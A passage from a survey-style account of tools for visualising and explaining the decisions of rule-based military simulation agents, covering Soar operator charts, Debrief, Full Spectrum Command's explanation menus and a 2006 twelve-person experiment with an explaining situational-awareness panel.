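The Tower of Hanoi gave the least informative chart. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The Soar program had a single operator, "move-disk", so the chart was one row of identical marks. It accurately recorded the operators applied but didn't show which disk went to which peg, so a reader couldn't tell how the program was solving the puzzle. The team concluded that operator charts would often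 need such details, and added a way to display them.

The example closest to a military simulation was dTank, a simple tank game in which programs control the players. A chart of one Soar tank began with a long flat stretch in which the tank repeatedly applied its "wait" operator because no opponent was in view. The chart then showed a burst of activity as the tank recognised an opponent, a pause while it waited for more information, and another burst as it decided to attack. On a map the tank might have been sitting still through most of this, but with the chart an observer could tell whether it was waiting for something to appear or had seen an opponent and was about to act.

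The same chart worked for agents built on other software. One was a model of mental arithmetic written in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. As the model repeatedly subtracted seven from a four-digit number, the chart showed a regular rhythm that broke when the model had to borrow from the hundreds column. Another was a dTank player written in Jess, a rule-based programming system. Its chart had phases similar to the Soar tank's, though Tor and colleagues could see that the program was simpler.

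The team estimated that an expert programmer who already knew a framework could connect it in about an afternoon. This meant opening a socket and changing the framework to send a message whenever a rule fired. Connecting Jess took three hours, including writing an interface that others could reuse. Once a framework was connected, a typical graduate student could chart a new program in about an hour. The team, which was under contract to the company that made VISTA, praised it as well designed and easy to use, but also found that it took some effort to learn.

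The developers reported what they noticed in their own charts, usually for programs whose task they already understood. This work did not measure whether the charts helped anyone. The developers also acknowledged the limits of the earlier evidence, writing that people who had used graphical displays "at least thought they understood the models more".

Better evidence comes from an older charting tool, the Developmental Soar Interface, which surprised people who knew Soar well. Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, had described Soar programs as searching for solutions within a "problem space", a set of possible states and the moves between them. When researchers loaded several programs into the tool, they found that most of the programs moved from one problem space to another or did very little searching. The programs' text traces had presumably contained the same information.

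### Snapshot or history

The panel and CaDaDis help users find different kinds of mistakes. In the invented intercept, a CaDaDis chart of the fighter's goals would show it correctly changing from patrol to intercept after two minutes. The mistake was about which aircraft was where, which the chart would not reveal because it shows operator names and not positions.

A history is better than a snapshot for spotting mistakes that consist of a pattern. For example, a pilot might keep abandoning its patrol to chase an enemy, only to give up after ten seconds and return. Each snapshot of its goal stack would look sensible. An operator who glanced at the panel now and then would see either "patrol" or "intercept", and might never suspect that the pilot kept switching between them. On a chart, the alternation would be obvious. The F-16s at RoadRunner that kept breaking off to fight enemy fighters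 would have shown a similar pattern, and an operator could have seen how much of each mission they spent on self-defence.

Replay partly combines the two, since the user can rewind the panel and step through snapshots. But the user has to remember earlier moments to compare them, and has to know roughly where to look. A chart can show the user which moment to look at, and the panel can show what the agent believed at that moment.

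*VizScript* (Jin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2008) joined several views in this way for a different sort of agent. These agents helped a team of people schedule activities, and each knew about only part of the plan. Some of the displays had a row for each agent or activity and a column for each moment, with colours showing, for example, the probability that an activity would succeed. When the user moved a slider, the displays went back to the same moment. The developers produced 40 displays for this one system and used them to find shortcomings in successive versions of it.

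For every change, VizScript also recorded the agent that made it, the time, the object, the property affected and its new value. It had to name the agent because each one held its own copy of shared objects, and the copies could disagree for a while after a change. The agents ran on computers whose clocks were not in step, so the software sent them all a signal at the same moment and used it to align their records to within a few milliseconds.

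A display for simulated pilots could use records of this form to chart beliefs as well as actions. If a flight leader classed a contact as hostile while its wingman classed it as friendly, their rows would have different colours until a radio message resolved the disagreement. Adding a row for the simulation's true data would also reveal the mistake in the invented intercept.

### Choosing what to leave out

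A screen has no room for everything in a simulated pilot's memory, so the panel's developers chose in advance what a person who knew air combat would want to see. This keeps the screen readable, but a mistake may lie in something they left out. For example, the wingman at COYOTE that would not turn was waiting for its leader to authenticate an order. Even a perfect display of contacts, weapons and routes would not have shown why it was waiting unless the authentication check also appeared among the wingman's goals.

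Jin and colleagues argued that people can't know beforehand which displays they will need. In their system the agents recorded a great deal, and users later wrote short scripts to pick out what interested them. An operator who saw something suspicious in one display could make another to investigate it. In one large test the agents produced about 600,000 records. These took up 57 megabytes, or about five when compressed, so storage was not a major obstacle even in 2008. VizScript read and processed the records in about 14 seconds.

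The user still has to write the script, which takes time that an operator has only after the exercise. One complicated display took 93 lines of VizScript instead of 1,214 lines of Java. That saves a programmer a lot of work, but a military instructor would find either impossible to write. The developers had not yet run a full study with users. A script also cannot recover information that the agent never recorded, so a programmer still has to decide beforehand what to log, even if the choice is much wider.

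VISTA's approach also works best with an agent that has explicit goals, as a Soar agent does. CaDaDis can chart any program that sends it a label and a time, which is why the team could connect three different frameworks so quickly. A semi-automated platoon could produce a good history by reporting each change of state, such as from "driving in column" to "returning fire". The platoon could not fill in a goal stack, because only the operator knew the purpose of the move.

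All three frameworks that the Penn State team connected run on rules that programmers write and name. If an agent's behaviour comes from learned numerical weights, it may have no item corresponding to "intercept enemy" to send to the screen. A developer could train a second program to guess the goal from the agent's behaviour, but the display would then show only that guess.

### Soar's own visualisation tools

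Soar now comes with some display tools of its own. Developers normally watch an agent through the Soar Debugger, which has a large window for debugging information and printed messages, a box for typing commands and further windows alongside. Soar's *visualize* command draws diagrams of the agent's working memory, semantic memory (general facts) or episodic memory (records of past situations). The user can choose a starting item and how many levels of connected information to include.

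Unlike a purpose-built panel, the command draws Soar's own data structures, so nobody has to write separate code to report them. It can also trace how an agent learned a new rule. When a Soar agent works something out in a substate, it can store the result as a rule so that it need not repeat the reasoning. The diagram shows the learned rule, the rules that contributed to it, and the dependencies among them. If a simulated pilot follows a strange rule that nobody wrote, a developer could use the diagram to find out where the rule came from.

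For an operator, though, the command is a poor substitute for the Situational Awareness Panel. It draws boxes and arrows, and has no built-in support for radar or missiles. The user has to type a command for each picture and needs a separate program, Graphviz, to produce it. Successive pictures can be saved in numbered files as a crude history, but there is no time slider or chart of decisions. The default settings also omit the links between goal states, so a developer who wants to see how the agent's goals relate has to turn them on.

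## Debrief and Full Spectrum Command: questioning simulated fighters after a mission

The Situational Awareness Panel shows what a simulated pilot believed and wanted, but the operator still has to work out which beliefs led to a decision. A system could instead let the operator ask, most naturally during the after-action review, when participants go over what happened in an exercise and why. Human pilots are used to describing an engagement from their own point of view and justifying their decisions. Two systems from the University of Southern California let simulated fighters take part in such a review. Debrief, from 1994, answered questions about the decisions of TacAir-Soar pilots, and Full Spectrum Command, a training game from 2003, answered questions about infantry platoons.

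### A question for a simulated pilot

In *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, Johnson (1994) gives the example of a fighter on patrol whose radar picks up an unknown aircraft. An E-2C, which scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the aircraft is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and returns to its patrol. Afterwards, the user asks Debrief to describe the mission, and it produces a summary in short English sentences. The user can select any sentence and choose a type of question to ask about it.

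In the example, the user selects "I started using my weapons" and asks for an explanation. Debrief answers that the pilot had chosen a path for the intercept and had satisfied its rules of engagement, the conditions under which it may attack. It adds that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have flown towards the other aircraft to reduce the distance. When the user asks about the rules of engagement, Debrief replies that the pilot knew the aircraft was hostile, had identified it electronically, and had received confirmation from the E-2C.

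### How Debrief re-ran a decision

Before the flight, a developer listed the parts of the pilot's working memory that might matter to an explanation and marked the decisions that users might ask about. During the flight, Debrief recorded each marked decision the pilot made, along with every listed item that had changed since the previous record. It stored these changes as learned Soar rules, which linked a value to an event. To recall a situation later, Debrief proposed possible values for each item, and the stored rules picked out the ones that had held at the time.

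When the user asked why the pilot had started using its weapons, Debrief rebuilt the pilot's memory at the time of that decision. It put a copy in a separate workspace, so that the experiment could not affect the battle simulation, and ran the pilot's ordinary rules on the copy. If the rules selected weapons again, Debrief had recalled enough to reproduce the decision. It then removed one item from the copy and ran the rules again. If they still selected weapons, the item had not mattered. If they led to a different action, Debrief recorded the item as a reason and the other action as an alternative. When the item had several properties, as the enemy aircraft did, Debrief then removed those one at a time.

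Testing every item like this could have taken many runs. Soar's learning mechanism reduced the number by creating a rule after the first run that contained only the conditions that had contributed to the choice. When Debrief removed something irrelevant, the new rule still applied and gave the result at once. The weapons decision needed only seven runs with altered memories. Debrief used two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which of its properties did. The learned rule already contained the answer, but a Soar agent cannot read its own rules, so Debrief had to discover the rule's contents by experiment.

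### A test of causes, with blind spots

Debrief removed a belief and checked whether the decision changed, which is the test of a faithful explanation. A printout of the pilot's memory when the decision was made would presumably have listed its heading, altitude and waypoints along with the hostile aircraft, leaving the reader to guess which of these affected the decision. A list of the rules that fired would have come closer to an explanation, but the reasons would have been hard to find among the programming details. Debrief also used the same rules that controlled the aircraft, so a programmer who changed those rules did not have to update a separate account of them.

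Johnson acknowledges that Soar's learning mechanism could not always detect when a decision had depended on something being absent. The wingman at COYOTE, for example, would not turn because its leader had not yet authenticated the order. Debrief could have reliably identified that reason only if the programmers had represented the missing authentication explicitly, for instance with the value "unknown".

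Removing one item at a time also fails when a decision has two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a pilot may treat an aircraft as hostile based on either an electronic identification or a controller's report. If the pilot has both, removing either one doesn't change the decision, so Debrief would count neither as a reason.

A re-run also doesn't check whether a belief was true. In the invented intercept described earlier, where a fighter mistook a friendly bomber for an enemy, Debrief would have correctly reported that the pilot attacked because it considered the contact hostile. To find the mistake, the user would also have had to ask why the pilot believed this.

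The military users who tried Debrief did ask such questions. Johnson showed its explanations to fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve, who often wanted to challenge statements in them, so he added questions about beliefs. He reports that the explanations were "extremely helpful" for checking the simulated pilot and building confidence in it, and that the pilots didn't much mind the clumsy English. But he doesn't give the number of participants or any scores. The trial is good evidence that experts wanted to ask about reasons, but it is unknown whether they caught more errors with Debrief than without it.

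Debrief could explain 66 types of event in fights between one aircraft and one or two opponents. This covered a small part of what TacAir-Soar pilots were doing by 1997.

### Full Spectrum Command

In Full Spectrum Command the player is an army captain who commands a light infantry company of about 120 soldiers fighting in a simulated town. The university's Institute for Creative Technologies developed the game with a commercial company, Quicksilver Software, for the US Army. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes how it works. The player plans the mission by giving each platoon a task for each phase, then watches it from the position of the captain, who may be some way from the fighting. Afterwards the player and an instructor can replay the mission from any viewpoint.

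The soldiers' behaviour can be hard to connect with the player's orders. When a platoon receives the order to clear a building, the software sends one squad to secure the perimeter and forms the others into an assault group. The group clears one floor at a time, with small teams taking a room each, and the software gives every soldier a position within the room. Other, faster software handles reactions such as returning fire. Van Lent and colleagues worried that players would feel their orders had no effect, or would blame the software for their own failures.

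Van Lent and colleagues called their remedy "Explainable AI", or XAI. They wanted to give the player "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from an order to the resulting behaviour. Core, Lane and colleagues wrote in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2006) that the 2004 paper coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence". Van Lent was an author of both papers. The idea was older than the term. Mycin, a medical program of the 1970s, could already explain its diagnoses, because doctors were unwilling to accept them without reasons.

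During a mission, the game wrote five kinds of time-stamped record to disk. One described each shot, including the shooter, target, weapon, range and result. The other four covered the creation of units and tasks and any changes to them. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. At the start of the review, the software searched these records for deaths, injuries, each unit's first contact with the enemy, and the beginning and end of platoon tasks. It marked these events on a timeline, where a cluster of marks often indicated a moment worth replaying.

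The player could stop the replay at any point, click on a friendly soldier and choose from a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon:

- What is its mission?
- What is the status of that mission?
- How has it divided itself for the task?
- How many soldiers does it have?
- How much ammunition is left?

To answer, the software read the log up to that moment, worked out the current state of each unit and task, and filled in the blanks of a prepared English sentence. If the player asked for the mission's status, the software might answer that second platoon was clearing the building, its first squad was securing the perimeter, and its second squad was waiting to begin the assault.

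This would help a player who thought the second squad had ignored the order. The fixed menu also ensured that the software could answer every question a player could ask. SoarSpeak and the radio templates never fully solved the equivalent problem for orders.

### Soldiers without reasons

None of the five questions is about why a step is needed. Van Lent and colleagues give "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" as an example of a question a trainee might ask but their system could not answer. The software contained the order of the steps but not their purpose.

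The same group met this problem again when it connected a new explanation program to both Full Spectrum Command and OneSAF, a US Army simulation then in development. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues report in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* that neither simulation's data supported any "why" questions. In OneSAF, for example, a team clearing a room threw in a grenade before entering, to suppress enemy fire. The software represented the throw as a step in a procedure but did not represent its goal. A faithful answer to "Why did you throw a grenade?" would have been that the throw came next. An answer about suppressing enemy fire would have taught the trainee more, but that was the programmer's reason and played no part in the simulated soldier's decision.

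Poor records made matters worse, although better records alone would not have supplied the missing reasons. Full Spectrum Command logged events rather than taking readings at regular intervals, so the explanation program usually could not determine where a soldier was unless the soldier had just fired or changed task. In one log extract, the game created a task and then updated it four times within 0.002 seconds. The updates only filled in the task's details, but a program that took each record literally would have interpreted them as the soldier repeatedly changing its plan.

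Gomboc and colleagues therefore recommend that simulations represent goals and the conditions for each action in a form that other programs can read. They also want the log to distinguish planned behaviour from reactions and direct orders, since a OneSAF soldier might fire because it had seen an enemy, whatever its task. *The Secret Life of Traces* (2026) similarly argues that, for software agents in general, a trace meant for explanation needs to include the agent's internal state or its surroundings as well as its observable actions. For example, "went to a restaurant" explains little without "was hungry" or "the fridge was empty".

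One solution is for a developer to write the purpose of every task into the game. Van Lent and colleagues considered this unwieldy, because someone would have to do it again whenever a task changed. They preferred to have the software plan from the basic principles of infantry tactics. It could then answer a "why" question by retracing its planning, and the explanation would match the behaviour because both came from the same process. They proposed this as future work, and it would be harder to build.

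### Which questions to allow

Early versions of Full Spectrum Command also let players ask about squads and the smaller teams within them. The developers removed these questions partly to keep the player focused on the platoons, as a company commander should be, and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not follow US Army doctrine. Van Lent and colleagues say these departures were not apparent to someone watching the soldiers.

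This is striking, if informal, evidence that explanations are useful. Even simple statements about who was doing which task exposed faults that were not visible in the replay. Removing the questions made some sense for trainees, who might otherwise have learned the wrong doctrine or lost faith in the game, but those questions were probably the most useful ones on the menu for anyone responsible for checking the software.

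Players could not question the enemy either, although a separate screen showed its plan. In live exercises, instructors often play the enemy and then tell trainees what they intended and how they reacted to the trainees' moves. Core and colleagues note that an Army training manual recommends this kind of feedback, which military simulations of the time did not provide.

The Army evaluated the game but not its explanations. *Training Effectiveness Evaluation of the Full Spectrum Command Game* (Christ and Beal, 2004) studied 54 officers on the infantry captains' course at Fort Benning, half of whom played the game alongside their normal coursework. Van Lent and colleagues, apparently referring to the same evaluation, report that 60 per cent of the soldiers thought the game had high training value and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The results did not mention the explanation system,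 and an officer could have valued the game highly without clicking on a soldier to ask a question.

### TRACE, and what each method costs

TRACE was a third approach. Karen Harper and Andrew Young presented it in May 2005 at SISO's 14th Conference on Behavior Representation in Modeling and Simulation, whose proceedings list it as a generic tool for tracing the workings of human behaviour models. According to Taylor and colleagues, a user could examine an agent's percepts (what it had sensed), beliefs and goals to find out why it had made a decision. TRACE explained the decision with a causal graph, a diagram whose links run from causes to effects. For a simulated pilot, such a graph might lead from a radar contact to the belief that an enemy is approaching, then to the goal of intercepting it, and finally to the launch of a missile.

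The user of such a graph can trace the links back from the launch without re-running anything, but the explanation is only as accurate as the links. If a programmer has drawn a link that the agent's rules don't contain, the graph will show a false cause, whereas Debrief's experiment would expose the error. Taylor and colleagues mention no test of TRACE with users.

In Debrief, the agent's own software produced the answers. Taylor and colleagues, who later chose an external explanation program, object that this hindered the agent's performance, but Johnson reports no measurement of a slowdown. The re-runs could hardly have affected the flying because they took place after the engagement. The recording took place in flight and must have used some processor time, but Johnson kept it fairly small. A typical mission added several hundred learned rules to memory, while a full trace would have had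 to record more than 6,000 rule firings.

In Full Spectrum Command a separate component answered questions for the soldiers. The game's AI already used 60 per cent of the processor's capacity to control up to 200 soldiers and civilians, which left little for explanations. Writing records to disk and filling in sentences afterwards required little processing during the mission. This method did not need a working copy of the soldiers' decision-making, but without one the software could not test what a soldier would have done if the facts had been different.

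A separate explanation program can also fall out of date. Core and colleagues describe three ways to give it knowledge of an agent's behaviour. If the simulation already represents goals, conditions and effects, the program can import them automatically. If the behaviour consists of if-then rules, a person can label the parts of each rule before importing it. If the behaviour is ordinary program code, someone has to write a second description of it by hand and revise that description whenever the code changes.

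### A doctor who explains a refusal

Core and colleagues tried their approach on a character that did have reasons for its actions. In their simulation, the trainee plays an American captain who must persuade a doctor to move a clinic out of an area where the army plans an operation. The doctor is a negotiating partner rather than an enemy, but has goals that conflict with the trainee's. In their example, the captain admits that an attack is coming, and the doctor refuses to move and ends the conversation.

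In the review, the trainee selects that point in the conversation and asks about the doctor's position, and the doctor replies that the negotiation is over. The trainee can then choose a new question from the menu, "Why did the negotiation fail?", and the doctor answers, "I no longer trusted the Captain". By asking more questions, the trainee can learn that the doctor felt less solidarity with the captain because the captain was committed to an act the doctor opposed. An automated tutor suggests where to look and checks whether the trainee has asked the important questions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues describe the group's work on adding such a tutor to its tactical simulations.

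These answers came from the rules and records that governed the doctor's trust, so they were closer to real reasons than any answer a Full Spectrum Command soldier could give. The system was still a prototype. It explained single steps of the doctor's reasoning, using English paraphrases that the developers had attached to the rules. The developers had also marked the teaching points in the sample conversation by hand. Connecting the explanation program revealed errors in the simulation's model of physical actions, much as the squad-level questions had in the earlier game. Core and colleagues planned an evaluation with the Army Research Institute but had no results to report.

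Later developers returned to explaining decisions by changing the facts, but for agents that had learned their behaviour. Charles River Analytics, a research company, built CAMEL, which uses a causal model to produce such explanations. In the company's example, a user asks "Why did the agent attack?" and learns that the agent would have retreated if a particular enemy's health had been 50 per cent higher. Debrief could show a user that a fact had mattered, because removing it changed the decision. An answer like CAMEL's also indicates how different the fact would have had to be, which is more useful to a trainee deciding what to do next time.

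## Adding explanations to the panel: the 2006 experiment

Soar Technology later extended the Situational Awareness Panel to answer questions and tested the new version on twelve people. From an earlier study of the original panel, the panel's developers had some idea of what users wanted to ask.

### What users wanted to know

Marios Avraamides and Frank Ritter ran that study with experts and novices and published it in 2002. Ritter's group at Penn State then sorted the questions that people had asked. In *An architectural overlay*, their 2006 report to the Office of Naval Research, Ritter and Haynes write that users needed a better description of the agent's procedural knowledge, meaning how it does things, and that there were many small parts to explain.

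Haynes, Cohen and Ritter later turned this work into *Designs for explaining intelligent agents* (2009), which sets out reusable designs for three kinds of explanation. Ontological explanations tell the user what something is, such as what a label on the goal stack refers to. Mechanistic explanations cover how the agent works, such as how it chooses a missile. Operational explanations cover how to use the system. The ontological and operational designs are useful because users need more than reasons. For example, someone who doesn't know what "get-missile-lar" means can't make much use of an explanation of why the agent is doing it.

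Taylor and colleagues started with the questions from the 2002 study, then widened their list using a general scheme for classifying the questions people ask. Wendy Lehnert published the scheme in 1978, and Arthur Graesser and others later refined it. Taylor's group chose seven of its categories. The table gives their examples, slightly shortened.

| Category | Question to the simulated pilot | What an answer requires |
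|---|---|---|
| Causal antecedent | Why did you fire your missile? | The events or conditions that led to the launch |
| Goal orientation | What is the "get-missile-lar" goal for? | The larger goal that it serves |
| Enablement | How were you able to fire? | The conditions that made firing possible |
| Expectational | Why didn't you fire? | The conditions for firing, and which of them did not hold |
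| Concept completion | Where is the enemy contact? | A fact about the situation |
| Quantification | How many missiles do you have? | A number |
| Feature specification | What is the missile's range? | A property of the object |

"LAR" stands for launch acceptability region, the area from which a missile has a reasonable chance of reaching its target. The goal in the second row is therefore to fly to where the pilot can usefully fire.

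A behaviour trace can answer most of the factual questions in the lower rows, but it is much less help with "Why didn't you fire?", because answering that requires information about what would have made the pilot fire. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a trace alone was "clearly" not enough, since it left out the rationale for choosing a goal and the justification for how the agent knew something.

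The Penn State group's own list included very similar items, such as the purpose of a model and why something else didn't happen. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both groups drew on the same 2002 study. They had little else to draw on. McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007) still remarked in *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems* that relatively little work had gone into listing and organising the questions an explanation system has to handle.

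### An explainer outside the pilot

The new panel used two agents. The performing agent was the TacAir-Soar pilot, which flew the mission and had no knowledge about explanations. The explanation agent, a separate program, answered the user's questions. It had no direct access to the pilot's decisions or knowledge, only to the behaviour trace that the pilot sent to VISTA, the toolkit on which the panel was built.

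To make up for this, the developers gave the explanation agent several bodies of knowledge of its own:

- Domain knowledge covered air combat in general. It included facts such as that an F/A-18 is a fixed-wing aircraft and that a Sparrow is an air-to-air missile.
- Design knowledge described how the developers had built the pilot. It recorded, for instance, that the intercept goal had certain preconditions and belonged under the goal of carrying out the mission.
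- Display knowledge listed what the panel could draw and linked each item to the thing it represented.

There was also a set of rules for putting an explanation together. An "explanation engineer" could change these rules to suit other users.

Users clicked on an item in the display instead of typing a question, and the panel offered the questions it could answer about that item at that moment. If they clicked on an enemy contact, for example, the software looked up the contact's properties and offered to give its bearing, range or altitude. As in Full Spectrum Command, users could ask only questions that the software could answer.

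Users could ask only about the present. To find out why a pilot had fired a minute earlier, a user replaying a log had to go back to the launch and ask what the pilot was doing then. This was inconvenient, but it removed one source of confusion, because every answer referred to the situation on the screen.

### From a click to an answer

Suppose a user replaying a mission sees the fighter leave its patrol. The user pauses the replay and clicks "intercept" in the goal stack.

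VISTA first identifies the data object behind the word on the screen and passes the request to the explanation agent, which has a matching entry for the intercept goal. The explanation agent checks the trace for the current facts, including that the goal is active, the range and bearing of a contact, and the pilot's remaining weapons. It then uses its design knowledge to find the goal's preconditions, the goal above it and the other goals the pilot might have pursued. Domain knowledge supplies general facts about the aircraft and missiles involved.

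The explanation agent then plans how to present all this, and the panel displays the result as a page of linked text beside the radar picture. For a goal, the page gives the conditions that led the pilot to adopt it, its purpose, and the alternatives, with the reasons the pilot is not pursuing them. In this case, the user might read that the pilot is intercepting because a hostile aircraft has come within the permitted distance, that the intercept is part of the pilot's mission, and that the pilot would otherwise have stayed on patrol.

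The user could then follow links in the text. Selecting the hostile aircraft might highlight it on the radar or open a page about it. The panel could also draw the launch acceptability region as a green halo around the target. The halo's shape depended on the target's orientation and the weapon the pilot had selected, so the user could quickly see whether the fighter was close enough to fire.

### The price of reconstruction

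The main argument for an outside explainer is that other projects can reuse it. Debrief, which answered questions by re-running the pilot's own rules, worked only with the agent it was part of. The explaining panel needed only a trace in the right form, so in principle it could explain an agent written in any language, even one that was no longer running. The pilot could also keep flying because it did not have to produce the explanations itself.

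However, developers could reuse little beyond the machinery, because each new agent needed its own design knowledge and each new field needed its own domain knowledge. Taylor and colleagues wrote this knowledge only for the part of TacAir-Soar that handled air-to-air intercepts, so extending the panel to bombing missions or refuelling would have meant describing those too.

The more serious drawback is that the explanation can be wrong. The page about the intercept goal takes the contact's range from the trace, so that part is information the pilot actually had, but it takes the preconditions from a description of the pilot's design, which is only what somebody believed its rules to be. If a programmer had left the distance limit out of the rules by mistake, the pilot would pursue an enemy at any range, and the description would still list the limit as a condition.

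What the user sees then depends on how the software uses that list. If it compares the condition with the trace, it can report that the pilot has started an intercept with the enemy too far away, which a tester needs to know. If it treats every active goal as having met its conditions, it will give a false reason and hide the fault. Even a plain list of conditions could help an alert user, who might notice that the range on the radar didn't fit. But the user would have to check the explanation, even though it looks like a report from the pilot.

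This matters especially for verification, where someone compares an agent with a written specification. The design knowledge and the specification both describe what the agent is supposed to do, and may well have come from the same people, so their agreement is no evidence that the agent is working properly. Only the parts of the explanation that come from the trace can provide that evidence. It would have been sensible to mark those parts, for example with a different colour.

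Domain knowledge can mislead in the same way. Taylor and colleagues' example gives the Sparrow missile a maximum range of five kilometres, presumably as a placeholder, since the real missile's range is far longer. If the explainer kept this figure while the pilot's rules used a realistic one, the panel could show a target as out of range just as the pilot correctly fired at it.

The Penn State group tried to reduce this risk by producing the agent and its explanations from a single source. In their language, Herbal, a developer fills in standard forms that describe the agent's goals, operators and conditions and note what each is for. Herbal then translates the description into Soar rules. Changing a condition in Herbal changes both the agent's behaviour and the explanation of it, so the two are less likely to become inconsistent.

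However, Herbal copies the notes about purpose into the Soar program only as comments, which don't affect what the agent does, so a mistaken note would cause no visible problem. Herbal was also less general than the explaining panel, since at the time it worked only for Soar agents written in Herbal. Ritter and Haynes report that developers had used it for systems of about 10 to 100 rules, while TacAir-Soar had thousands. They thought it could answer nearly all the types of question users had asked, but that the explanations still needed to be easier to use.

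### Twelve people and three intercepts

Before every large exercise, someone has to check that the simulated pilots behave correctly. Taylor and colleagues tested their panel on this task. "Face validation" was among the most widely used methods for it, despite known weaknesses. In face validation, testers watch the agent in the simulation and compare what it does with a list of requirements.

The experiment had twelve participants: six system testers and six knowledge engineers. The testers had some experience of software engineering but had never developed intelligent agents and knew nothing about the behaviour they were to check. The knowledge engineers had programmed agents for air combat and knew the rules that governed them, but generally had not flown. The researchers had also wanted to include military experts, but none were available.

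Half of each group, chosen at random, used the explaining panel. The other half used a reduced panel designed to give roughly the information a tester would get from the JSAF simulation. Both panels showed the altitude, speed and heading of the agent and its enemy, and the agent's weapons, waypoints and routes. Both also let the user rewind. Only the explaining panel showed the enemy's range and bearing, the agent's goals, the mission's milestones, and written summaries of the situation and of individual items.

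Everyone watched recordings of the same three missions, in random order. In each, a TacAir-Soar pilot intercepted a single enemy aircraft:

- In the first mission, the pilot did everything correctly.
- In the second, it chose the wrong missile for the target.
- In the third, it began the intercept too early under its rules of engagement.

Before watching, participants studied a description of a correct intercept, including the decisions the pilot should make, and answered questions on it. While using the panel, they answered questions about whether the pilot was behaving correctly, and they answered a final set after the last mission. The recordings ensured that everyone saw the same behaviour.

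### What the participants could see

Both groups did very well overall. When a decision was visible in the aircraft's behavior, most participants answered the questions correctly with either panel. So the ordinary view was usually enough for faults of this kind, at least for someone who had just read what to look for.

The panel with explanations had three reported advantages. Its users were better at describing the pilot's "cognitive behaviors", the perceptions and decisions that nobody could observe from outside. They were more accurate about specific times and distances. Their performance also varied less between missions, and most of them detected errors much more consistently.

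The first two results are less impressive than they sound. The explaining panel displayed the pilot's goals and a written description of its situation, so users could look up much of what the other group had to infer. It also displayed the enemy's range, which users of the reduced panel presumably had to estimate from the picture. The results usefully show that people could find and understand the information on such a crowded screen, but not that anyone's judgement of the pilot improved.

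Taylor and colleagues found that a faulty decision was sometimes obvious from what the aircraft did. At other times, such as when the pilot took "the right action or nearly the right action" for the wrong reasons, the fault was subtle or completely imperceptible. The important result is that most people with the explaining panel could still detect errors consistently.

An early intercept is nearly right, because the fighter attacks a genuine enemy that it would have attacked a little later anyway. Someone watching only the fighter's movements would see a competent attack. To recognise the fault, the tester has to know how far away the enemy was when the pilot committed to the attack, and what distance the rules allowed.

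Faults of this kind are worth catching because the agent may behave badly when circumstances change. For example, a simulated pilot that always fires the first missile on its list would pass every test in which that missile suited the target. If the ground crew loaded the missiles in a different order on the day of the exercise, the pilot would fire the wrong one. A display of the pilot's reasons could have revealed the fault during testing.

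As Taylor and colleagues describe the missions, however, none had a pilot that did everything correctly by luck. In each faulty mission, the pilot either chose the wrong missile or started at the wrong time. A pilot that was correct only by luck would have been the hardest test of the panel, because participants could have judged it only by the displayed reasons.

### How far the result reaches

It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the result, because the experiment compared the complete explaining panel with one that lacked the explanations and several other features. Nobody in the experiment used the original panel, which showed the pilot's goals and the enemy's range without explanations. A tester who saw "intercept" appear on the goal stack with the enemy at 60 kilometres could conclude without a written summary that the pilot had started too soon. A third group with the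 original panel would have shown whether the new text was worth the effort of writing the design knowledge.

The published summary gives no scores, so we can't tell how large any of the differences were. With six people on each panel, even a large difference could be due to chance. If all six users of the explaining panel had caught an error and only three of the others had, a gap at least that wide would still occur about 18 per cent of the time between two equally good displays. The summary also doesn't report how many people found fault with the correct mission, which matters because people who are given more to examine may find more to be suspicious of.

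The testers and the knowledge engineers differed surprisingly little. Taylor and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of the task, the participants' fairly similar backgrounds, and instructions thorough enough to bring the testers up to the engineers' level. If they are right, the result is encouraging for people who have to check simulated forces they didn't build. But only three testers and three engineers used each panel, too few to rule out a real difference. The study therefore left largely open whether different users need different information, which was one of the questions it was meant to answer.

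The absence of military experts makes this worse, because they had asked to see the simulated pilots' reasoning and would have judged it differently. A fighter pilot can recognise a poor choice of missile without a written description, and might dispute the description itself. An expert might also have less patience with links and summaries than an engineer who works with such software every day.

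The participants also didn't have to control anything. They watched one aircraft fight one opponent, could rewind as often as they needed, and knew that their job was to look for mistakes. An operator in a live exercise may have a dozen aircraft to watch, most of them doing nothing wrong, and no reason to click on one rather than another. The operator also has to find a fault in time to correct it. If the pilot chooses the wrong missile, the operator has to notice before the launch, whereas a tester working from a recording can report the error to a programmer the next day.

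## Assistant software between the operator and the forces

An operator controlling a dozen simulated aircraft has little time to open a display for each one and read its goals. While developing the Situational Awareness Panel, Soar Technology also tried putting a layer of software between the operator and the forces. The operator states what they want, and the software works out the detailed orders and reports back only what seems important.

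The main project of this kind was CIANC3, which ran from about 2002 to 2006. Its name is short for *Cooperative Interface Agents for Networked Command, Control, and Communications*, the title of its final report (Wood, Zaientz and Lickteig, 2006). The US Army was then planning Future Combat Systems, a programme in which one officer would command soldiers and robots together. Most of the robots did not exist yet, so the project used simulated ones, and its "commander" was in practice an operator of computer-generated forces. *Using Intelligent Agents to Control Teams of Robotic or Simulated Entities* (Wood and Zaientz, 2004) proposed the same software for people who run simulated forces in training and experiments.

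*An Intelligent Interface-Agent Framework for Supervisory Command and Control* (Wood, Zaientz and colleagues, 2004) divides the commander's work into acting on the battlefield and understanding it. CIANC3 was meant mainly to help commanders give orders and adjust plans, while a sister project, BINAH, dealt with what information to show and when. In practice the two overlap, because software that carries out an order also has to determine what to report about it.

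### A staff made of software

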